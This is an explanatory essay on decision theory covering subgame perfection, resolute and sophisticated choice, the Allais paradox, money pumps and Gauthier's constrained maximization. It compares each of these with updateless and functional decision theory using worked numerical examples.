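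According to Wakker, other economists generally assumed that the choice after tails stayed as it was in the original best policy, which favours the gamble. He argues that the agent should reconsider both choices together. Since the best remaining policy takes the sure $40 in either case, she should take it after heads. In his procedure, the agent lists her strategies, calculates the probabilities of the outcomes under each, chooses the strategy with the best distribution, and follows it throughout the tree. He takes the idea of following one strategy throughout from work on resolute choice by McClennen and the economist Mark Machina.

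Dai's UDT1.1 of 2010 has almost the same steps, with a "mathematical intuition" to calculate the probabilities when other programs depend on the agent's own. It also shares a practical drawback with resolute choice, which Wakker calls intractable because a decision now may depend on everything that could have happened in the past but didn't.

Agents of this kind violate an axiom called independence, which says that a preference for one option over another should survive if we mix both with the same third option in the same proportions. Rabinowicz (1995) describes a result that the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld published in 1988 about sophisticated planners like Ulysses. If such a planner violates independence, she will sometimes stop accepting a plan when a later option in the tree is replaced by one she likes exactly as much. Seidenfeld considered this a failure of coherence. On his view,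 the best plan in the table may also be unavailable to her, because she would abandon it partway through the tree. The table and the tree are therefore equivalent for expected-utility maximizers in ordinary decision problems, but may not be for other agents.

### Threats that nobody tests

With a second player, we can no longer ignore observations that have probability zero. Suppose one firm, the entrant, is deciding whether to enter a market where another firm, the incumbent, has no competition. The game tree has one move by the entrant and, if it enters, one by the incumbent, which can either share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. The normal form is below, with the entrant's payoff first.

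| | Share if the entrant comes in | Fight if the entrant comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Enter | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only her own. In one equilibrium of this game, the entrant comes in and the incumbent shares the market. In another, the entrant stays out because the incumbent's strategy is to fight. The threat doesn't lower the incumbent's payoff as long as the entrant stays out. But if the entrant came in anyway, the incumbent would get −1 by fighting when it could have had 1 by sharing.

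The economist Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter requirement, subgame perfect equilibrium, which Wikipedia's *Game theory* dates to 1965. A subgame is a part of the tree that can stand as a game on its own, starting from a point that the player moving there can identify. Selten required the players' strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those they don't expect to reach. The incumbent's decision after entry is a subgame, and its best act there is to share, so Selten's requirement rules out the equilibrium with the threat.

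Selten later gave another reason to reject the incumbent's plan to fight. Suppose an entrant who means to stay out comes in by mistake with a small probability ε. Fighting then gives the incumbent 2 − 3ε on average, and sharing gives it 2 − ε, so sharing is better whenever ε is above zero. If every information set has some chance of being reached, the payoffs at each one count toward the ex ante expected payoff.

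In the same work, Selten used a table called the agent normal form, which has a separate player for each information set. A person with two information sets becomes two "agents" with the same payoffs, each choosing one act rather than a whole strategy. Suppose we change the payoffs in Dai's game with two rooms so that the copies earn $20 if both choose A, $10 if both choose B and nothing if they differ. Both copies choosing B is an equilibrium of the agent normal form, because neither gains by switching alone. A single player choosing a policy for both rooms would pick A in each. UDT1 leaves the copies in roughly the position of Selten's agents, and Dai's repair recombines the two choices into one strategy.

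### Does it matter how we draw the tree?

Subgame perfection depends on details that the normal form leaves out. Suppose the incumbent has to write its instruction, "share" or "fight", before it learns what the entrant has done, and the entrant can't read it. If the entrant stays out, the instruction has no effect. This game has a different tree from the original but the same table. It has no separate subgame after entry, because the incumbent doesn't know whether entry has happened when it writes the instruction. The equilibrium with the threat is therefore subgame perfect in this tree, although it was not in the original one.

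The mathematician F. B. Thompson had already shown in 1952 how such trees are related. He gave four ways to redraw a tree:

- swap the order of two moves when neither player sees the other's move before choosing
- combine successive moves by the same player into a single move
- add a move that has no effect on the result, at a point the player can't distinguish from one where her move matters
- split or join information sets when the player's own earlier moves make the difference irrelevant

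Adding a move that has no effect turns the original entry game into the one with the sealed envelope. As *Axiomatic Justification of Stable Equilibria* explains, Thompson proved that these changes can turn any game into any other with the same normal form, if neither has chance moves. For his theorem, strategies that always give the same results count as one.

Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, required that two game trees with the same normal form have the same solution, and called this requirement invariance. They also allowed a final chance move to be replaced by its expected payoffs. It seems odd that an irrelevant extra move, or a different way of drawing the same decision, should change what rational players do.

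One objection is that payoffs can coincide for different reasons. When the entrant stays out, the incumbent gets 2 under both of its strategies because it never acts on either. In another game, two different outcomes might both be worth 2, and the table would look the same. Also, neither the tree nor the table shows what the incumbent would believe about an entrant that came in despite the threat, such as whether it had made a mistake or knew something the incumbent didn't. *Extensive and strategic forms* (Stalnaker 1999) separates games from models for games, and a model can include such beliefs.

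Even a game theorist who accepts invariance has no reason to carry out a threat that has failed. Kohlberg and Mertens list backward induction beside invariance among the conditions that seem necessary for a stable solution. Backward induction means working from the end of the tree and choosing the best act at each point, and in the entry game it leads the incumbent to share. In the table, sharing is as good for the incumbent as fighting in one row and better in the other, so a player who avoids weakly dominated strategies would also not choose to fight. Invariance then requires the same choice in the tree with the sealed envelope, so it doesn't justify the threat in the original tree.

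If the incumbent could publish a binding instruction before the entrant moved, it should choose "fight", because the entrant would read the instruction and stay out. This would be a different game with a different normal form, since the entrant could respond differently to each instruction and would therefore have four strategies instead of two.

An FDT agent may fight even without a binding instruction. Suppose the entrant predicts the incumbent's policy with accuracy α and stays out if it predicts a fight. The incumbent's two policies are then worth

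- fight: 2α − (1 − α) = 3α − 1
- share: α + 2(1 − α) = 2 − α

Fighting is the better policy if the prediction's accuracy, α, is above 75%. At 90% accuracy, fighting yields 1.7 on average and sharing yields 1.1. If the entrant mispredicts and comes in anyway, an FDT incumbent still fights and gets −1, because it treats the entrant's prediction as depending on its policy. Neither Thompson's theorem nor invariance implies that dependence.

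## How does resolute choice justify carrying out an earlier plan?

Someone who chooses a whole strategy at the start may prefer to do something else partway through the decision tree. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen (1990) argued that she can still rationally carry out the strategy. He called this resolute choice, and he was trying to solve a problem that came from economics.

### Plans that stop looking best

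Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person deciding how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over time. At time τ, she values a consumption plan C at

Φ(τ) = ∫ λ(t − τ) × u[C(t), t] dt

Here u is the utility of what she consumes at time t, and λ is a weight that depends on how far away t is. As τ moves forward, distant dates get closer, and their relative weights may change.

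Suppose she gives today a weight of 1, tomorrow 0.5 and the day after 0.4. On Monday she can plan to have a treat worth 10 on Tuesday or one worth 14 on Wednesday. The treats are worth 5 and 5.6 to her on Monday, so she plans to wait. On Tuesday they are worth 10 and 7, so she takes Tuesday's treat, although she has learned nothing new. Strotz showed that someone who reconsiders plans of this kind will reliably keep to them only if λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, so that the weight falls by the same proportion in each period. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, she would prefer Tuesday's treat on both Monday and Tuesday.

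A person who doesn't notice the conflict between her earlier plans and her later preferences keeps dropping those plans. If she does notice it, she can bind herself or choose the best plan among those she will actually follow, which Strotz called consistent planning. Strotz bound himself by taking his salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although this meant giving up some interest. He did not count sticking to the original plan as a third strategy. He thought it wasn't rational to obey a plan because it used to be the best one. He described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", each with her own weights for satisfaction at different times.

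### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Plans can also come apart for someone whose tastes never change, if she doesn't maximize expected utility. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, describes three ways such a person could choose over time:

- A naive chooser starts on whichever plan looks best from where she is, without asking whether she will keep to it.
- A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will prefer at later nodes and works backwards from there to her first choice.
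- A resolute chooser picks a plan and sticks to it.

At the last node, the naive and sophisticated choosers both do what they then prefer, though only the sophisticated chooser predicted what that would be. The resolute chooser does what her plan requires, even if she would have chosen differently without a plan.

The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known test case. It has four lotteries, each with 100 tickets.

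| | 1 ticket | 10 tickets | 89 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 but L4 to L3. If the independence axiom is right, the 89 tickets shouldn't affect either choice, because L1 and L2 pay the same on them, and so do L3 and L4. Buchak thinks these preferences can be rational, and she represents them with risk-weighted expected utility. This starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds the gain in utility from each step up to a better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's example is an imaginary agent, Rhoda, for whom r(p) = p², so unlikely improvements count for less.

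Suppose Rhoda assigns utility 0 to nothing, 1 to $1 million and 2 to $5 million. Then

L1 = 1
L2 = 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × (2 − 1) = 0.9901

and she prefers L1. She also has the other Allais preference, since L3 is worth 0.0121 and L4 is worth 0.02.

The first choice can be split into two stages. Rhoda draws a ticket and learns whether it is one of the 89. If it is, she gets $1 million. If it is one of the other 11, she can take $1 million or gamble on a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Planning to take the million gives her L1, and planning to gamble gives her L2, so at the start she plans to take the million. But once she knows that she has one of the 11 tickets, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and the million is worth 1. If she is a naive chooser, she gambles and ends up following L2, which she ranked below L1 at the start.

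By contrast, an expected-utility maximizer with the same utilities values L2 at 1.09 and L1 at 1, so she plans to gamble. She still prefers to gamble after drawing one of the 11 tickets.

### Hammond's argument for expected utility

Peter Hammond would blame Rhoda's preferences. In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), he used "consequentialism" in a technical sense, to mean that what is acceptable in a decision tree depends only on the consequences available in it, not on the tree's shape. He also required an agent to behave the same way in part of a tree as she would if that part stood alone. He applied these requirements to all finite trees, so we can build whatever finite tree we need for an argument. The argument for independence runs as follows.

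1. Suppose that an agent who can have lottery A or lottery B chooses A.
2. Put that choice inside a larger tree, where she reaches it with probability p and otherwise gets C. The choice between A and B is the same as before, so she again chooses A.
3. Her behaviour in the larger tree therefore gives her A with probability p and C otherwise.
4. A single choice between "A or C" and "B or C", with the same probabilities, makes the same consequences available. She must therefore choose "A or C".

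She still prefers A to B when each is mixed with C, as independence requires. Hammond also showed that her choices must fit a single ranking, and that if they are continuous in the probabilities, she maximizes expected utility. His *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022) again considers finite trees and the subtrees that continue from their later nodes.

For Rhoda, A is the gamble, B and C are both $1 million, and p is 0.11. Hammond's argument implies that she should prefer L2 at the start, because she would gamble at the later node.

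### McClennen gives up separability

McClennen showed how ordering and independence follow from several plausible conditions on choice in a tree, and then asked which of them to weaken. Four of his conditions matter here. In informal terms, they are:

- *Simple reduction.* If the agent makes one choice and chance does the rest, she ranks her options by the lotteries they give her.
- *Normal-form coincidence.* She ranks the plans in a tree as she would rank them in the equivalent table.
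- *Dynamic consistency.* If a plan is best at the start, she still finds it acceptable at the later nodes it leads to.
- *Separability.* At a later node, she chooses as she would if the tree began there.

Rhoda can't satisfy all four conditions. Simple reduction and normal-form coincidence make taking the million her best plan. Dynamic consistency requires her to carry it out, but separability requires her to gamble.

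A naive chooser gives up dynamic consistency. A sophisticated chooser gives up normal-form coincidence, because she rules out plans she knows she would abandon, even though the table still lists them. McClennen's resolute chooser gives up separability. She takes the million after drawing one of the 11 tickets, even though she would gamble if she were offered the same choice without an earlier plan.

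The second step of Hammond's argument requires separability. McClennen rejected separability because, he argued, a chooser who keeps it does worse by her own standards.

### What resolve is worth

We can illustrate this numerically with a decision tree that the philosopher Rachael Briggs proposed as an objection to Buchak. Rhoda can choose between L1 and L2 before drawing a ticket, or wait until she knows whether she has one of the 11 tickets. She gets a small bonus for waiting. Suppose the bonus adds 0.005 to the utility of every outcome.

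| | At the start | With one of the 11 tickets | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Waits, planning to take the million | Gambles | 0.9951 |
| Sophisticated | Chooses L1 now | Has nothing left to choose | 1 |
| Resolute | Waits, planning to take the million | Takes the million | 1.005 |

The sophisticated Rhoda knows that if she waited, she would gamble and end up with L2 and the bonus. She prefers L1 without the bonus to that, so she turns down the bonus, even though it is free. The resolute Rhoda gets the million and the bonus whichever ticket she draws.

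McClennen defends resolute choice pragmatically, by appealing to how well the agent does. Critics of preferences like Rhoda's often argue that they make her lose something she could have had. McClennen replies that she loses nothing because of her preferences if she can carry out a plan, and that the loss comes from treating each later choice as a fresh start.

It's less clear whether the later Rhoda has to benefit too. According to Buchak, a resolute chooser's plan could reflect her earliest preferences or a compromise among the preferences she has at different times. The distinction matters because Rhoda's earlier and later selves don't always both gain from resolve. They do in the tree with the bonus, where resolve leaves her with 1.005 if she draws one of the 11 tickets, while a sophisticated Rhoda would have had 1. Buchak compares the two selves to players in a game whose equilibrium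 is worse for both than another possible outcome, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Without the bonus and the chance to choose early, resolve leaves the later self worse off. A sophisticated Rhoda would then gamble after drawing one of the 11 tickets, and at that point she would value the gamble at 1.65. A resolute Rhoda has only the million, worth 1. Resolve raises the value of her position by 0.0099 at the start but lowers it by 0.65 at the later node. A defence based on benefit to both selves therefore works for the tree with the bonus but not for this simpler one. To recommend resolve in the simpler tree, we would have to give the earlier preferences authority over the later ones, and Strotz would have asked where that authority comes from.

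### Tickets she did not draw

Resolute choice also makes Rhoda's decision depend on outcomes that she already knows can no longer happen. Suppose the 89 tickets pay nothing instead of $1 million. Her two plans are now L3 and L4, and she plans to gamble. If she draws one of the 11 tickets, she faces the same options as before, but her plan now requires her to gamble because the tickets she didn't draw would have paid nothing.

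The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that this dependence can be reasonable. He held that a risk an agent has borne may still matter after she learns how it turned out, so she should still take it into account when she chooses. Rhoda would still evaluate her options as parts of a lottery with 100 tickets, valuing taking the million at 1 and gambling at 0.9901.

In Machina's example, a mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. The coin lands heads, which means Abigail wins. The mother now prefers to give Abigail the treat, although she was indifferent between the children before the toss. If she ignored the toss, she would want to toss again.

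In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) replies that the mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat fairly" and "Abigail gets the treat unfairly" are different outcomes for her. Once we describe the outcomes that way, she is responding only to what she can still bring about. This seems right about the mother, but a similar description is harder to find for Rhoda, who may care only about money and risk. Buchak also warns that theorists can make almost any pattern of choice fit expected utility if they can describe outcomes as finely as they like, with no other restrictions.

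### Gustafsson's case against resolve

Gustafsson defends expected utility theory with money pumps, which are sequences of offers that lead an agent to pay for something she could have kept for free. In his money pump for Allais preferences, the agent foresees what she would choose later and pays at the outset to avoid it. Whatever happens, she ends up worse off than if she had turned down every offer. A resolute agent could avoid this loss by planning to turn down the offers and then doing so. Gustafsson therefore asks what could make her keep to the plan when the time comes.

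Rhoda might still prefer to gamble but take the million anyway. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because her preferences are supposed to cover everything she cares about. He discusses a reply, which he traces to Gauthier, that she is still better off following the plan than if she had never adopted it. This is true in the tree with the bonus, since 1.005 is more than 1. But once she has drawn her ticket, she can't choose never to have adopted the plan. She can only take the million with the bonus or gamble with the bonus, and she values the gamble at about 1.66.

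Another possibility is that adopting the plan changes what she wants, so that she no longer prefers to gamble. Gustafsson thinks anyone who says this has conceded his point, because if Rhoda has to replace her preferences to escape the loss, something was wrong with the original ones. He adds that changing her preferences is a further option that should appear in the tree. If it were expensive enough, she would decline it and face the same problem as before. He objects similarly to the idea that adopting a plan makes her *unable* to gamble. That would be another option missing from the tree, like Ulysses's rope, and people do seem able to break their plans.

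Finally, Rhoda might care about keeping to her plans, or about not being exploited. Gustafsson replies that it would be irrational to care about these things for their own sake. By the later node, any reasons she had for adopting the plan no longer apply, and the opportunity she missed is a sunk cost. He also considers a milder rule that he finds in Rabinowicz, which tells an agent to follow her plan unless she prefers not to. This rule doesn't give Rhoda a reason to follow her plan, because she prefers to abandon it.

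These arguments rely on what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that the rationality of an option at a node depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a post on a personal blog, objects that his case against resolute agents relies on this principle, which updateless theories reject. Gustafsson answered a similar objection on the Effective Altruism Forum by saying that his book uses the principle in its money pumps and then defends it separately, arguing that an agent at a later node has no reason to care about what she could have chosen earlier.

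So he defends the principle rather than simply assuming it, but his defence probably won't persuade someone who rejects it. When he asks why Rhoda should still care about her plan, he accepts only answers about the outcomes she can still reach. McClennen answered that she does better by being the kind of agent who carries out plans, which is a fact about the whole decision tree.

Buchak traces the disagreement to two views of what an agent is. On one view, an agent is a series of momentary selves, each of which makes its own choices and can influence later selves only as it might influence other people. Sophisticated choice suits this view. Briggs objects that the sophisticated Rhoda could have had the million and the bonus, because she could perform each act in the sequence. Buchak replies that no momentary self could choose the whole sequence. Each self did the best it could, but together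 they did badly, like players who reach a poor equilibrium.

On the other view, the agent is the person who lasts through the whole decision tree, and she can choose a strategy once and for all. It would be odd for her to treat her own later acts as fixed facts to plan around, so resolute choice is the natural method. Buchak doesn't decide between the two views, but she says resolute choice may be the better option for someone with Rhoda's preferences if one person over time is more unified than a group of people.

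### How close is this to updateless decision theory?

McClennen's resolute agent and Dai's UDT1.1 agent both rank whole policies ex ante and then follow the best one. As a result, both violate separability and may have to base their actions on possibilities they know did not happen. Gustafsson asks why Rhoda should care about the other 89 tickets, and the same question applies to someone who pays $100 in counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed tails.

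They give up separability for different reasons. In *Connections*, a later chapter of his book, McClennen describes resolute choice as the answer to "a very specific problem", how to stay consistent over time when one's way of evaluating risks doesn't fit expected utility. An agent who maximizes expected utility, and whose tastes stay the same, doesn't need it in an ordinary tree. UDT1.1 maximizes expected utility and satisfies independence, but it violates separability because other agents predict its policy, so what it would do at one node affects the payoffs at another. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, a forum post that maps decision theories on several axes, separates how an agent scores gambles from how her choices before and after receiving information are related. Rhoda scores gambles in an unusual way, whereas a UDT1.1 agent uses the standard one.

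McClennen's agent also differs from the UDT agent in timing, because she adopts a plan at a definite moment and carries it out later. If she hears about counterfactual mugging before the coin toss, she can adopt the policy of paying, and after tails she pays. If she first hears about it after the coin has landed tails, she has no plan to carry out, and refusing is better from her current position. The UDT agent pays in both cases. She doesn't have to adopt a plan, so Gustafsson's complaint that an option is missing from the tree doesn't apply to her.

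Resolute choice and UDT also differ over who has to benefit. If resolve is justified only when both the earlier and later selves gain, it supports paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, because the later self has had her ride, but not paying after tails in counterfactual mugging, because the later self gets nothing. To reach UDT's verdict, McClennen's agent would have to follow the plan that was best from her earlier standpoint even when her later self only loses.

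Resolve also leaves open how an agent should evaluate a plan. Suppose a resolute agent who follows CDT learns about Newcomb's problem after the predictor has filled the box or left it empty. Taking both boxes is then the plan with the best causal effects, so she adopts it and carries it out. Had she planned before the prediction, she would have planned to take one box, for the same reason that a CDT agent would bind herself to do so. An FDT agent takes one box no matter when she learns of the problem, because she treats the prediction as depending on the output of her decision function. McClennen's four conditions don't address this kind of dependence. He did consider interaction between people, and in 1988 he compared his approach with Gauthier's, in which the agent's disposition affects how other people treat her.

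## How does constrained maximization make it rational to keep an agreement?

McClennen's resolute chooser deals mainly with her own later selves, whereas David Gauthier was more interested in agreements between people. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that an agent who wants only to do as well as she can may have reason to keep an agreement even when she would gain by breaking it and nobody could punish her.

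In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) illustrates the problem with a story adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week, and her neighbour's a week later. Both would do better harvesting together than alone, but the neighbour has to help first, and he will do so only if he expects her to help him in return. She is about to sell her farm and retire to Florida, so once her own crops are in she has nothing to gain by helping him, not even a good reputation. He knows this, so he doesn't help, and each harvests alone.

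### Two dispositions

A straightforward maximizer, in Gauthier's terms, always chooses the act with the highest expected utility for her at the time. A constrained maximizer will do her part in a fair joint plan, even if cheating would give her more expected utility, as long as two conditions hold. She must do better if everybody follows the plan than if nobody does. And given what she expects the others to do, cooperating must leave her better off than if nobody cooperated.

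Suppose an agent in a prisoner's dilemma gets 1 if only her partner cooperates, 2/3 if both cooperate, 1/3 if neither does and 0 if only she does. A constrained maximizer who thinks her partner will cooperate with probability c expects (2/3)c from cooperating. This is more than the 1/3 she gets when neither cooperates if c is above one half, so she cooperates if she thinks her partner will probably do the same. She defects against anyone she believes is a straightforward maximizer.

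McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, notes that the two types may behave alike for a long time if they play the dilemma repeatedly, since both can be expected to copy the other player's previous move. But if the game has a known last round, only a constrained maximizer will cooperate in it, and only if she expects the other player to be one too.

Looking like a constrained maximizer while being ready to cheat would be better still. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) recalls making this point to Gauthier, who replied that people are too "translucent" for this to work. Others can judge a translucent person's disposition better than by guessing, though not with certainty.

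### When does constraint pay?

Gauthier worked out how readable people would have to be for constrained maximization to be rational. Joint cooperation gives each person u″, and joint non-cooperation gives each u′. When one person exploits another, the exploiter gets 1 and the exploited person gets 0. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. When two constrained maximizers meet, they recognize each other and cooperate with probability p. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward maximizer, there is a probability q that she mistakes him for a constrained maximizer and he exploits her. In all other cases, both get u′.

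Both types therefore start from u′. A constrained maximizer gains u″ − u′ whenever she and another recognize each other, and loses u′ whenever someone exploits her. A straightforward maximizer gains 1 − u′ whenever he exploits someone. Their expected payoffs are

constrained: u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′

straightforward: u′ + rq(1 − u′)

The constrained maximizer does better if

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/(r(u″ − u′))

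With u′ = 1/3 and u″ = 2/3, the right-hand side becomes 2 + (1 − r)/r, or (r + 1)/r.

| Share of constrained maximizers | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 90% | 2.11 |

Suppose that half the population is constrained, p is 2/3 and q is 1/5, so that p/q is 3.33. Constrained maximizers then get an average payoff of 0.411, and straightforward maximizers get 0.400. If people were completely transparent, q would be zero and constrained maximizers would do better however rare they were, as long as they had someone to cooperate with. They would never do better if nobody could tell the types apart, because p and q would then be equal.

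Gauthier treats r as given. Sobel, in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, quotes him as saying that an agent choosing a disposition takes the dispositions of others "as fixed". With the same p and q, constraint is the better choice only if r is above 3/7, or about 43%. Below that proportion, a newcomer does better as a straightforward maximizer, and if everyone reasons like the newcomer, the proportion stays too low for constraint to be the better choice. Franssen, in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that the argument may apply only to a single agent joining a population of rule-followers who don't themselves choose rationally.

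Franssen also takes account of accidental exploitation, in which one constrained maximizer recognizes another who fails to recognize her. With the payoffs above, this slightly raises constrained maximizers' average payoff, because one gets 1 and the other gets 0, for a mean of 1/2, when otherwise each would have got 1/3.

Sobel considers an agent who thinks that other people's dispositions are *not* independent of her own. In the extreme case, everyone is her twin and chooses the disposition she chooses. She then compares a population in which everyone is constrained and averages 1/3 + p/3 with one in which everyone is straightforward and gets 1/3, so constraint does better for any p above zero. FDT is designed to account for this kind of dependence, but Gauthier's derivation leaves it out. His agent chooses a disposition for its causal effects, much as a CDT agent would if she could bind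 herself in advance.

### From a useful disposition to a rational act

The inequality shows at most that it is advantageous to *be* a constrained maximizer. The farmer still has to decide whether to help once her own crops are in. McClennen explains that the disposition benefits a constrained maximizer through the opportunities it gives her, not through the choices she then makes. Gauthier needs the further premise that an act is rational if it comes from a rational disposition. Parfit, among others, rejects this premise.

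Gauthier defends the premise by asking how an agent's aim gives her reasons. He imagines a critic who agrees that the farmer should convince herself that returning help is rational, because she could then sincerely promise it, but who thinks this useful belief would be false. The critic argues that an act should be judged by whether it makes the agent's life go best from then on, just as a belief should be judged by whether it is true, even when a false belief would be more useful.

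Gauthier answers that we can judge a way of deliberating by its whole effect on the agent's life, including the choices it opens up to her, instead of judging each act separately. The farmer who would return help gets help with her own harvest, so her way of deliberating serves her aim better, and Gauthier counts the acts it recommends as rational. He argues that we shouldn't accept an account on which rational deliberation defeats its own purpose if another account is available, but he doesn't claim that his critic's position is inconsistent.

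### The criterion of 1994

In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh summarizes Gauthier's earlier theory, from 1984, as the view that it is rational to carry out an intention if forming it maximized expected utility. This is close to UDT, except that Gauthier's agent has to form the intention first.

Parfit tested the earlier view with a case in which two people are on a desert island and one tries to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. She protects herself by becoming someone who ignores threats, and lets him see it. In a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. On the earlier view, she should refuse and die, because she could expect to gain by becoming someone who ignores threats. Parfit says that Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later gave it up.

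*Assure and Threaten* replaces the earlier test with a comparison that the agent makes when the time comes to act. It applies if she has done something, such as giving a sincere assurance, that she could not have done while intending to take one of the options now open to her. She then estimates two things:

- how well her life will go if she chooses the best act that fits her commitment
- how well it would have gone if she had made no commitment of this kind

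An agent keeps her commitment if doing so makes her life go at least as well as it would have gone without the commitment. If keeping it would make her life go worse than that, the commitment has proved foolish, and she does whatever is now best for her. The life without a commitment serves only as a benchmark, since she can't choose it in either case.

Gauthier explains the choice of benchmark with two examples. Someone promises to meet a friend "come what may", forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. He would have done better to promise nothing, so he may break his word. Someone else offers $100 for an object the owner would have sold for $50. Suppose it is worth $120 to her. She offered more than she needed to, but paying still leaves her $20 better off than if she had made no offer, so she should pay. If she felt free to back out of any bargain she could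 have improved on, sellers who knew this wouldn't deal with her.

### The toxin puzzle

Gauthier applies the criterion to a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A scholar who is very good at reading intentions will put $1 million in an agent's bank account at midnight if he believes that she intends to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make her miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. Whether she gets the money doesn't depend on whether she actually drinks the toxin.

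By then she has either been paid or not, and drinking will only make her ill. Kavka thought it couldn't be rational to drink. But if she knows at midnight that she will have no reason to drink, she can't sincerely intend to, so she doesn't get the money. On Gauthier's criterion, she compares being a millionaire and ill for a day with being neither. Since she prefers the first, she should drink.

He adds that most people would agree to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube set to release the toxin into their mouths at eight, if that would convince the scholar. Deciding to drink brings the same million without the unpleasant night. His critics can agree that deciding is the better method and still deny that drinking is rational when nothing forces the drinker to do it. Levy's *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* argues that Gauthier fails to show that the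 rationality of the intention carries over to the act.

An FDT agent also drinks if the scholar's belief depends on what her decision function will return in the morning. But if he detects only a mental state at midnight, which she could produce without later drinking, her best policy would be to produce it, collect the money and pour the toxin away. Gauthier argues that she cannot choose this policy. An agent can sincerely intend to drink and later fail to do so, but if she plans from the start not to drink, her intention is not sincere.

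### Threats that fail

The criterion treats threats differently from assurances. In another of Gauthier's stories, two farmers share a lane to the public road. One says he will stop helping to maintain it, because he expects the other to do the work anyway. She threatens to let the lane fall into disrepair. If he stops regardless and she carries out the threat, she will have no usable lane. If she had never made the threat, she would have had a usable lane but done all the work herself, which she prefers to having no lane. So she shouldn't carry out the threat, and since she can foresee this, she can't sincerely make it.

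When the time comes to honour an assurance, it has already worked, because the other person has helped, whereas a threat has failed by the time it has to be carried out. Gauthier had previously defended nuclear deterrence by arguing that an agent could rationally retaliate if threatening to do so had been her best bet. By 1994 he thought this ignored what she had learned since, which was that the threat had not in fact made her life go better.

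He saw that the new criterion also ruled out some useful assurances. Suppose the farmer gets 5 if her neighbour doesn't help. If they help each other, she gets 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, and she learns which before it is her turn to help. Promising to help whatever happens is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to her, which is more than the 5 she gets without his help. But if she is unlucky, keeping her promise leaves her with 0 when she could have had 5, so the criterion doesn't require her to keep it. The most she can sincerely promise is to help if she is lucky. That promise is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to the neighbour, but he can get 9 without helping her, so he declines and she gets 5.

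Gauthier recovers some of these cases by letting the agent commit to a general policy. A firm may retaliate against a competitor's price cut, even at a loss to itself, if its policy of retaliating leaves it better off overall than having no such policy. Suppose that each successful threat earns the firm 10 and that carrying out a failed one costs it 50. With nineteen successes and one failure, the policy leaves it 140 ahead, so it retaliates. If retaliating would cost 1,000, the policy would leave it worse off than having none, and it should not retaliate. Gauthier calls threats that would be this disastrous to carry out "apocalyptic" and concludes that a rational agent can't sincerely make them, however unlikely they are to fail.

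Counting past benefits also creates a difficulty. Parfit changes the island story so that ignoring an earlier threat saved the woman's life, and a rescue party has just landed. If she hands over the coconut, she will soon be free. But without her disposition to ignore threats, she would already be dead. If we judge the disposition by comparing her life with the one she would have had without it, she should therefore refuse and die. Parfit suggests asking instead whether the disposition is good for her *now*. He points out that Gauthier would then lose his argument for keeping promises, because being trustworthy often benefits people only while they are negotiating.

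### Where the criterion parts from UDT

In counterfactual mugging, suppose the agent resolves before the toss to pay $100 on tails, and the coin lands tails. Paying leaves her $100 poorer than if she had never made the resolution, so by Gauthier's criterion she should refuse. The predictor foresees this, so it would not have given her the $10,000 on heads.

To compare the two approaches in general, let v be what the agent gets in some circumstance by following a plan, and w what she would have got there without it. If the only alternative is to have no plan, UDT requires

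Σ P(circumstance) × (v − w) > 0

Gauthier's 1994 criterion requires v − w to be at least zero in the agent's actual circumstance. In counterfactual mugging, v − w is 10,000 on heads and −100 on tails. UDT averages the two values, but after tails Gauthier's agent considers only the −100. The table applies both tests to one-off cases, assuming that the other party can predict the agent well enough for UDT to favour the plan.

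| When it is time to act | Following the plan | Without the plan | Gauthier (1994) | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | $999,000 | $0 | Pay | Pay |
| Toxin puzzle, in the morning | $1 million and a day's illness | Neither | Drink | Drink |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | −$100 | $0 | Refuse | Pay |
| Uncertain harvest, after bad luck | 0 | 5 | Don't help | Help |
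| Market entry, after the entrant ignores the threat | −1 | 1 | Share | Fight |
| Mechanical blackmail, after the letter arrives | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000 | Pay | Refuse |

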